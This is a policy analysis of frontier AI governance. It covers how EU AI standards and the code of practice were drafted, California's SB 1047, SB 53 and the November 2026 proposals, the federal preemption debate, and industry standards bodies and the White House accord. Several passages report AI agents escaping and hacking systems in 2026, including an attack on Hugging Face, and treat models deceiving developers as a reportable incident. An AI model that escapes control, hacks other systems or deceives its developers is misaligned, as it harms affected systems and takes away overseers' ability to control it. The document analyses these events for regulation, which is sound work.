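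In the committee's defense, the Commission says that the work needs people who know how companies build these systems, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers. Commission officials also attend the meetings, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed every draft and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. The Commission can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect, or it can write its own specifications instead. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after publication.

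These checks are better at catching a committee's carelessness than at making up for a vague law. The Commission's job is to compare the standard with the Act, and it says it can't otherwise interfere with the technical content. If the Act requires only that risk be "acceptable", the Commission has little basis for judging a numerical limit in the standard. Parliament has then left the committee to decide what risk is acceptable, and the committee may leave that decision to the company.

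A better argument for standards that set procedures is that no single limit would suit both hiring software and a power grid. A company that has to write down its own limit also gives others something to challenge. A regulator could ask, for example, why one firm tolerates ten times as many wrongful rejections as its rivals. But this works only if a regulator reads the company's documentation and is prepared to act before the harm is done. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, a record of the company's mistake would be of little use afterwards.

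### Which AI standards could work

In 2020 a group of privacy advocates, publishers and browser makers launched a successor to Do Not Track called Global Privacy Control, which also sends a short signal from the browser. California law gives residents the right to stop businesses from selling their data, and the state requires businesses to treat the signal as a request to stop. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California accused it of ignoring such requests, among other things. The right is narrower than what the advocates wanted at W3C, but the advertisers' agreement wasn't needed because legislators had decided what the signal meant.

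A large buyer can have a similar effect. The American government helped establish the standard container sizes by reserving its shipbuilding subsidies for ships that would carry containers of those sizes. Governments that buy AI systems, or insurers that cover the companies making them, could likewise insist on a standard. The shipping lines also had another reason to conform, because a container is more useful when every port can handle it.

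Some AI standards would save time for labs, regulators and outside evaluators alike, such as a common format for reporting incidents or a common way to count the computing power used in training. An outsider could check whether a lab had followed either standard, and neither would require agreement about how dangerous AI is. Companies might still fight over the details, as Büthe and Mattli would expect, but the dispute would be about how to divide the gain from a shared standard.

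Labs that expect to be ahead would lose from a limit on the pace of development. In a voluntary standards body, they could weaken the limit or ignore it, so the body would have to choose between a strict standard that few labs follow and a loose one that changes little. The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same choice unless labs had something to lose by ignoring its standards.

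Legislators could instead set the limit themselves and ask a committee how to measure it. If a law banned the release of any model that gave a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, for example, someone would still have to define the tests and the passing score. Choosing the score would bring back some of the value conflict, since a lower bar for "substantial help" would keep more models off the market. The tests would also need revising far more often than standards bodies usually manage. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to produce a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

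## Independent experts asked to draft AI rules in California and the EU

California and the European Union have both asked independent experts to draft rules for frontier AI, hoping for a text that neither the companies nor their critics had written. The government sets the question in each case, and the experts have no vote on what happens to their answer.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to stop the largest AI models from causing mass casualties or comparable damage. According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to write safety protocols before they began training, be able to shut their models down and assess the risks. They would also have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, according to LegiPlex, and the state's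 attorney general could have demanded the full report. The attorney general could also have sued a developer whose model caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat.

The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did investors who feared that it would discourage developers from publishing their models for anyone to use. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

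Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people would use the models. He also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", a phrase that the R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction* quotes with approval. The veto left the state with no law on catastrophic risk, and Wiener could change that only with a bill that Newsom would sign.

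### Whom Newsom asked, and what he asked them

Newsom asked three people for help: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

Li was not neutral about SB 1047. That August, she had published an article arguing that it would hurt academic researchers and small developers. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* mentions that she had also co-founded an AI company, World Labs. Seven months after the experts' report came out, Cuéllar joined the trust that is meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, according to Anthropic (2026), and he has since become the company's chief global affairs officer. This doesn't show that he favoured Anthropic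 in 2025. But people who draft AI rules often have skills that AI companies want to hire, and a conflict-of-interest check at appointment can't detect job offers that come later.

The wider group was more balanced than its leadership. Bengio reviewed the draft, and so did Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many claims about catastrophic risk. The group published the draft in March 2025, invited comments and finished it in June.

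Newsom's question probably shaped the California report more than the experts' own views did. The Governor of California (2025) described the task as developing "workable guardrails" for deploying AI. Therefore, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) discuss how to oversee frontier models, but none of their eight principles concerns how fast anyone should build them. They also decline to argue for or against any particular law.

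The report helped the pro-caution side by taking a broad view of what counts as evidence. It accepts forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened, and points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. It also says the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and even since the report's own draft. For instance, one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

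The experts Bommasani and colleagues cite still disagreed about the gravest risks. Some thought such risks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months. Bommasani and colleagues did not choose between these views. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with rules that would produce more evidence. Companies would publish more about their safety work, outside evaluators and whistleblowers would get legal protection, and governments would collect reports of accidents.

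Deferring the dispute this way was reasonable if the evidence would arrive in time. But the report set no date for returning to the dispute and named no finding that would justify stricter rules.

### What survived into SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as little more than whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. He expanded it that summer, and his office said the experts' report had heavily influenced the changes. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

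The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophe as an event that injures or kills more than 50 people or does at least $1 billion of damage (MultiState, 2025). The table compares the law with the earlier bill, the experts' report, and the proposals California published in November 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert report (2025) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | State proposals (November 2026) |
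|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | State could sue over serious harm or an imminent threat | No proposal | Penalties only for breaking the law's own duties | No main proposal |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | No proposal | No requirement | Developers must prove they can, and the state may order it |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | Favours outside evaluation | No requirement | Outside testing at every stage, by licensed auditors |
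| Transparency | Publish safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Publish more on safety, testing and data | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Also disclose computing used to automate AI research |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Favours a reporting system | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
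| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Favours protection | Protects employees | Also protects contractors and former employees |

The pro-caution side gave up liability, shutdown and audits, which were the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a company or made it pay heavily. The pro-speed side, which had faced no state law on frontier safety, accepted one. But the law placed only a light burden on companies, because many already published safety frameworks voluntarily. It mainly stops them from quietly abandoning those frameworks or making false statements about catastrophic risk.

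The penalties show how much weaker the new law was. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing to train the model, or $100 million for a model with a $1 billion computing bill. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties.

The experts were only partly responsible for this. They proposed nothing on liability or shutdown, but they did want outsiders to check companies' claims. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that SB 53 originally included third-party audits starting in 2030. The legislature then removed them, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to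 Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. A September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) likewise mentions changes made "to address opposition concerns". The companies could therefore bargain again after the experts had finished, and the resulting law relied more on trust than the report had.

These concessions won the bill a broad majority. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

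### The law's first year

SB 53 partly meets the test of specific terms. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and a regulator can prove that a company reported an accident three days late. But each company writes its own framework, and one that promises little is easy to follow.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in the reporting rules. Under the law, a loss of control is reportable if it kills or injures someone, or if a model deceives its developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. An attack that hurt nobody could fall outside both categories, even though the experts had hoped to collect this kind of evidence. In September Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the list of reportable incidents to include such attacks (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

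In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company lacked proper safeguards and obstructed state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If a court agrees, it may impose some of the liability that SB 53 left out. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and SB 53 gave officials no power to shut down a dangerous model.

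*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favorable to the law, calling it a critical first step while asking for better evaluation, fuller incident reports and a response to recursive self-improvement. The assessment is well informed but not independent, because Cuéllar and several others who worked on the 2025 report also contributed to this one.

The compromise broke down at its first serious shock. Kuang writes that Newsom's September order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the requirement for a "kill switch". The dispute had continued since the veto, but until that summer the governor had sided with the bill's opponents.

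### The November proposals

Newsom again convened experts, this time Jason Goldman, a former technology executive and White House official, and three professors, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the resulting proposals, under which the state would set baseline standards, require outside testing throughout a model's development, order shutdowns in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The proposals would restore two of the three provisions that SB 53 had dropped, shutdown and audits. The cap goes beyond SB 1047 because it would directly limit a kind of AI development.

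Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling legislators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that they get more work. Under the proposals, California could revoke the licence of an auditor who wasn't independent enough. Officials, rather than companies, might also choose who audits whom. Like blind appointment in arbitration, this would weaken the tie between a broker and the side that pays.

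Two groups of experts, working for the same governor seventeen months apart, produced very different lists. This is partly because the people changed, though Hadfield had also reviewed the 2025 draft. New evidence explains more of the difference, because there had been dozens of escapes and attacks by AI agents in between. Newsom had also changed his question. In 2024, after vetoing a strict bill, he wanted workable guardrails. In 2026 he asked how to require outside evaluation and a kill switch, which helps explain why the answer included both. The first group wrote its own report, while the second advised a state agency that wrote the recommendations.

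People who favour speed can fairly complain that Newsom changed his standard of evidence. The R Street Institute raised this objection before the summer's attacks, arguing that an earlier order lacked the evidence he had demanded in 2024. Since the attacks, the objection is weaker against outside testing than against a cap on self-improvement, because the danger a cap addresses is still mostly a forecast.

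The proposals are not law. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to act quickly, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports. On 7 December legislators introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Legislators cut audits from SB 53 after the experts had finished, and could do so again. But they have already restored some auditing by passing SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

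### How the EU wrote its code of practice

European legislators decided what duties AI companies would have before they called in experts. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to document the model and respect copyright. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice would explain how to carry out these duties until European standards bodies produced a standard.

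The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, researchers, campaigners, publishers and governments. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups, read the participants' comments and wrote the text. Participants could object to a passage but could not vote on it.

Bengio chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. He had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, so the pro-speed side had as much reason to distrust him as the pro-caution side had to distrust Li. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel worked on both the European code and the California report. Using the same people helps governments write compatible rules, but any blind spot these experts share is probably in both texts, so agreement between the texts is not independent confirmation.

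The chairs held separate workshops with likely signatories, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. They had a practical reason, because a voluntary code would have been nearly useless if no major developer signed it. W3C had learned this from Do Not Track. But the need for signatures also gave companies influence that other participants lacked.

### What changed in the safety chapter

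The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, missed the legal deadline of 2 May, and finished the code on 10 July. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk.

The first draft named six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, companies had to assess only four of these in every case, and the final text kept those four. Discrimination became one of the further risks that companies should consider, and automated AI research one of the capabilities they should examine when looking for other dangers. Campaigners against the harms that AI already does lost the most from this, not the no-race camp. The campaigners'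 priorities had seemed secure when drafting began.

The final code kept outside evaluation, which California's legislators were about to drop. A developer must have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase their number.

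The chairs standardised a procedure for the central value question of how much systemic risk to accept. Each company must set its limit in advance, explain why it chose that limit, and not proceed if the risk exceeds it. One company could accept a hundred times as much risk as another, and both would have followed the code. The AI Office sees each company's reasoning and can challenge it, but the code sets no numerical limit for officials to enforce.

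The rules for reporting incidents are clearer. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Companies send the AI Office full reports on their models but have to publish only summaries, and only if publication would help reduce risk.

### Who signed, and why refusing was costly

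Twenty-six companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that some companies objected more to the terms on copyright, where their interests conflict with those of publishers and artists, than to those on catastrophic risk.

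Meta must still comply with the AI Act despite refusing to sign. A company that hasn't signed must show by some other means that it complies, and can expect more questions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This default put the European experts in a much stronger position than the Californians. If the drafting had failed, AI companies would still have had to obey the Act but would have known less about how to comply. Delay therefore put pressure on the companies, which is unusual in the AI dispute. The companies still managed to narrow the list of compulsory risks and keep the right to set their own limits. The pro-caution side won outside evaluation and duties that a company can't escape by withdrawing its signature.

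It is too early to say whether companies have carried out the code, because the Commission could not enforce the duties behind it until August 2026. The dispute has quietened somewhat but not ended. When legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems that year, they left those for general-purpose models in force, even though many companies had asked for delay. When AI agents began escaping, the Commission already had a text covering loss of control, whereas California had to start drafting one. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so a company could dispute whether the Act covers an agent that escapes from a test.

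### Common ground, or the hardest questions left out

Supporters of both texts can say that the experts found the part of the dispute that could be settled. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still agree that companies should publish their safety plans and report accidents. The likely alternative in California was another veto, which would have left no law in place when the agents began to escape. A modest law also establishes officials, reporting channels and habits that a stricter law can use. New York and Illinois might not have copied a bill as contentious as SB 1047.

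The less favourable reading is that the experts made agreement possible by leaving out the questions in dispute. Neither text specifies how fast AI should develop or how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 also has no audit or shutdown requirements and no liability for harm. A company could comply with it without changing what it planned to build.

For California, the second reading fits the parts of SB 1047 that came back within a year, since SB 53 had only postponed those questions. But requirements to publish safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers are mostly no longer controversial, and the November proposals extend them. Postponing the rest might have been wise if SB 53 had been collecting the evidence needed to decide. It collected that evidence badly, since a company's public accident did more to change Newsom's mind than anything the law required companies to report.

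The European code settled more value questions, largely because legislators had already decided in the Act that dangerous models need outside scrutiny and that companies must answer for failures. The chairs let companies decide the questions that legislators had left open, such as how much risk is acceptable.

### Preemption, where nobody agreed on a drafter

American politicians have also argued since 2025 over preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on AI. No group of experts that both sides accepted had the job of drafting it. When California's experts published their report, Congress was already considering one attempt, a moratorium on state regulation of AI in President Trump's spending package, as Government Technology notes. The moratorium offered the pro-caution side nothing in return, and the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

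That autumn some people on both sides began to discuss a "grand bargain" in which the pro-speed side would get preemption of many state AI laws and the pro-caution side would get federal safety rules for frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, proposed a version that would turn SB 53 into federal law. The political analyst Anton Leicht supported the idea but thought Ball's offer was too small, because SB 53 didn't seem to be in enough danger for its supporters to make concessions to protect it. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht suggested adding light pre-release testing, or some regulation of AI companies as a whole, while keeping the safety rules narrower than the preemption.

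Leicht argued that people who worry about extinction from AI and people who want rapid progress should make a deal because both were about to lose influence. He expected that once voters began to care about AI, they would care mostly about jobs and children, and politicians would ignore both sides. Yet each side thought it could do better by fighting. According to Leicht's *The Devil You Know*, the pro-speed side believed it had all the leverage, while safety advocates hoped that side's allies in the White House would soon lose power.

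Such optimism can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, and each has an even chance of winning. Each would then accept anything above 40, which leaves 20 to share. If one side instead puts its chance at 60% and the other puts its own at 70%, they will demand at least 50 and 60. These add up to 110, so no split of the prize will satisfy both.

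A trusted mediator could have helped with this and with two other difficulties. Safety groups that offered to negotiate risked angering their allies and looking desperate, so Leicht thought the talks had to begin in private. The two sides also distrusted each other. The deal dominated private conversations at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and Leicht recalls in *A Coalition For The Future* that many people there had been on opposite sides of the fight over SB 1047. A conference could get them talking, but nobody there had the authority to propose a text on behalf of both sides.

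Even with a perfect mediator, the pro-caution side would have gained its frontier rules partly by giving up state laws that protect children, workers and consumers, which mattered most to other people. Leicht suggested that separate federal action could satisfy some of them. Without it, the deal would have benefited the two sides and left groups outside the negotiations worse off.

In December 2025 Trump tried to preempt state AI laws without a deal, by issuing an executive order. The order exempts some subjects, including child safety. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* reports the main legal objection, that only Congress can override state law. A year later there was still no deal. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Congress seems unable to compromise while the states fill the gap. Members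 had nonetheless introduced several federal bills on frontier AI by late 2026.

The two sides have no agreement to carry out or breach, and they are still fighting. Each has gained something from the lack of a deal. The pro-caution side still has SB 53 and the laws modeled on it in force, and the pro-speed side has so far avoided a comprehensive federal safety law for frontier developers.

The escapes of 2026 did much to make frontier safety a popular cause in California, although Leicht had doubted that warning shots would have that effect. Safety advocates who refused to trade in 2025 now have stronger proposals before the state legislature than the grand bargain would have given them. They could not have known that the accidents would come so soon, or that the first ones would do so little damage.

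## Company accords and industry-run standards authorities

Without a federal law on frontier AI, the American government has relied on promises from the companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration that independent experts would help test their new models before release, and that they would guard the models against theft and share information about dangers. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises. Days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety practices but can't punish a member for ignoring them. Three years later the Trump administration was again asking companies to promise outside scrutiny.

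### Hassabis's proposal and the stalled executive order

According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei suggested in June 2026 that the government could supervise frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation. On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of American brokerage firms.

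Companies would submit each frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. The plan would eventually give the pro-caution side a test that could block a release, while normally limiting the review to a month for the pro-speed side.

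Peers' *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reported that Altman, Nadella and several investors praised the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis roughly agreed on outside testing and on a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Officials privately admitted that they could no longer leave the industry alone. They had already improvised restrictions twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

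Trump signed an order in June that set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, ArcaMax reports. In July the White House began to consider going further, with a body like FINRA that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets. Officials drafted a second executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李 (Li Jia) blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. Both could be true, since the two executives may have swayed officials who already had doubts.

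The default suited Zuckerberg and Huang, so they only had to keep the government from changing it and didn't need to offer an alternative. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before it would do more. Those three companies already agreed on most of the plan, and the executives who objected to it were from other companies.

### The September call for pacing and the replies

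Pacing had support inside the labs before Amodei's essay of 12 September. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The three labs had also begun to discuss a standards body privately, The Information reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the discussions on 15 September.

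Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's call. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports opposition from Huang, who said the idea of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science", and from Trump, who dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to the labs deciding who writes them.

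A broker would need to treat Huang's and Gomez's objections differently. Huang disputes the danger, so good evidence from a tester he trusted might change his mind. The same evidence would not address Gomez's objection and might even make matters worse, because it would strengthen the case for a body that he expects his larger rivals to control. Gomez would need a say in how that body worked.

The private talks between the labs don't alone show which motive was stronger. They look suspicious from Gomez's position, but companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would also have had to start by talking to each other.

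### How FINRA makes its rules stick

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses their staff, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. It is a private nonprofit funded by its members (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its power comes from a law that requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to stop dealing with the public.

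The SEC supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's new rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties. A firm that loses before the SEC can go to a federal court. Public members also outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* mentions a worry that public members may have their own conflicts of interest, which can gradually shift the board's attention away from the public.

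FINRA's history shows why it needs a supervisor. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many shares on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when it might have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares could lose an extra $125. FINRA's predecessor, which the dealers belonged to, had not stopped them. The SEC censured it in 1996, and it agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. But a supervisor doesn't catch everything. The SEC and FINRA both examined Bernard Madoff's firm without discovering his fraud.

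An AI body that the labs set up on their own would have neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor. Suppose a lab could earn $2 billion by releasing a model before the body had finished testing it, and expulsion would cost the lab $300 million in lost customers. The lab would do better to release the model and be expelled. If American law barred non-members from selling frontier models, expulsion could cost the lab most of its revenue, and it would probably wait for the tests.

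Hassabis's plan would have started with voluntary tests and led to such a law. The American electricity industry took this route. After a blackout in 1965, power companies formed a council to write reliability standards, and compliance remained voluntary for almost forty years. After a blackout in 2003 cut power to about 50 million people, Congress made reliability standards compulsory, and the council's successor now enforces them under a federal regulator. Because of the voluntary period, the industry already had standards to build on when Congress acted. But it took a disaster to make them compulsory, and an AI disaster might be harder to recover from than a blackout.

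The Council on Foreign Relations thinks a body like FINRA could work, but says its designers would have to deal with several differences from FINRA. FINRA's examiners have never made a finding that was itself a national security secret, but AI testers soon would. The body would also be a major target for spies because it would have access to every lab's unreleased models. That access would depend on each lab's permission unless a law guaranteed it. The public might not trust the body if it tested for the dangers companies and security agencies fear but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

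The Council on Foreign Relations also compares labs that pay their own evaluators to banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments, partly because banks could take their business elsewhere. Under the proposed remedy, labs could pay for shared testing equipment, but only funders outside the industry could pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Labs would then not fund work on the question that most divides the two sides. But if the government supplied the money, the definitions would depend on a government with its own preferences about how fast AI should develop.

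### Recruiting neutrals for the Standards Authority

After the executive order stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with a standards body without government oversight. As of late September, they tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

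The authority would set standards for accident reports and for outside testing of models before release. It would also accredit independent auditors and work out how labs should carry out safety promises they have already made. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some members thought CAISI had too few resources. The planners hadn't settled the terms of membership, and no report explains what the authority could do to a lab that broke its rules.

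Li lists six people whom the working group discussed. The group had not yet contacted some of them and may no longer have been considering others.

| Candidate | Possible role | Relevant ties |
|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior leadership | Advised the Trump White House on AI; former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposed SB 1047 |
| Arati Prabhakar | Senior leadership | Directed the Biden White House's science office when it obtained the 2023 promises |
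| Condoleezza Rice | Senior leadership | Secretary of state under George W. Bush |
| David Friedberg | Senior leadership | Entrepreneur and investor; hosts a podcast with David Sacks |
| Beth Barnes | Science adviser | Founded and runs METR, which evaluates the labs' models; used to work at OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | Science adviser | Sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation; advises CAISI; used to work at OpenAI |

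The list is balanced between Republicans and Democrats, which could help the authority survive a change of government. It is less balanced between speed and caution. Krishnan and Friedberg are closer to the pro-speed side. Barnes and Christiano have spent years working on the danger of losing control of AI, but they were candidates to advise the authority, not to run it. Nobody on the list comes from Tegmark's no-race camp or represents companies like Cohere.

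If Kydd is right, a broker with known, moderate views can be more believable than one with no views, so these people's opinions don't disqualify them. Their other posts are a bigger problem. Christiano helps govern the foundation behind one of the labs that the authority would set standards for. Barnes would advise a body that accredits auditors while running an organisation that might need its accreditation. They could resign from these posts or stay out of certain decisions, but few experts on frontier models have never worked for a lab or depended on one for access.

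The labs would also choose the people who judge them. Someone as well known as Rice could resist by resigning publicly, which would embarrass the labs far more than a critical report that few people read. Hörner and colleagues found that a mediator may need to be ready to walk away, and the same may be true here. But a leader can resign only once, and might be reluctant to damage an institution after spending two years building it.

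The companies left out also have reasons for distrust. Meta and many companies that publish their models for anyone to download were not expected to be part of the first evaluations, although the standards might cover them later. The authority would decide which models count as "frontier" and so need testing. Its founders could set the threshold so that a new competitor faced expensive tests just as it began to catch up. A threshold chosen for good reasons could have the same effect, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the founders had intended it.

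### The accord that six companies signed

While the labs were planning their standards authority, the White House obtained a separate set of promises. On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not.

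Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord's four points. Companies are to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how well those models follow their developers' intentions. They are to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders are to assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review the company's progress. None of the points mentions pacing. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no penalties, saying that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

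The accord probably required the least new commitment from Anthropic, which had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, but he could sign because the accord didn't require one. He and Amodei both called it "a start", though they want very different things to follow.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to decide what the federal government should do about AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has experience of supervising FINRA from his time as chair of the SEC. His vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The members also include the vice president and David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils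 AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to finish its work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study the risks to computer systems, the biological risks and the problem of controlling models. Michael was to build a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

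The accord originally had no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some in early December. By 31 December each company would form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it would set minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The December list names SpaceX, while reports in September named xAI, which Musk also runs.

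These dates let outsiders check whether companies have kept part of the accord. On 1 January, for example, anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the companies set no date for the auditors to finish, and each company can choose its own auditor and write its own minimum standards. A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm on 31 December to carry out a narrow audit with no deadline.

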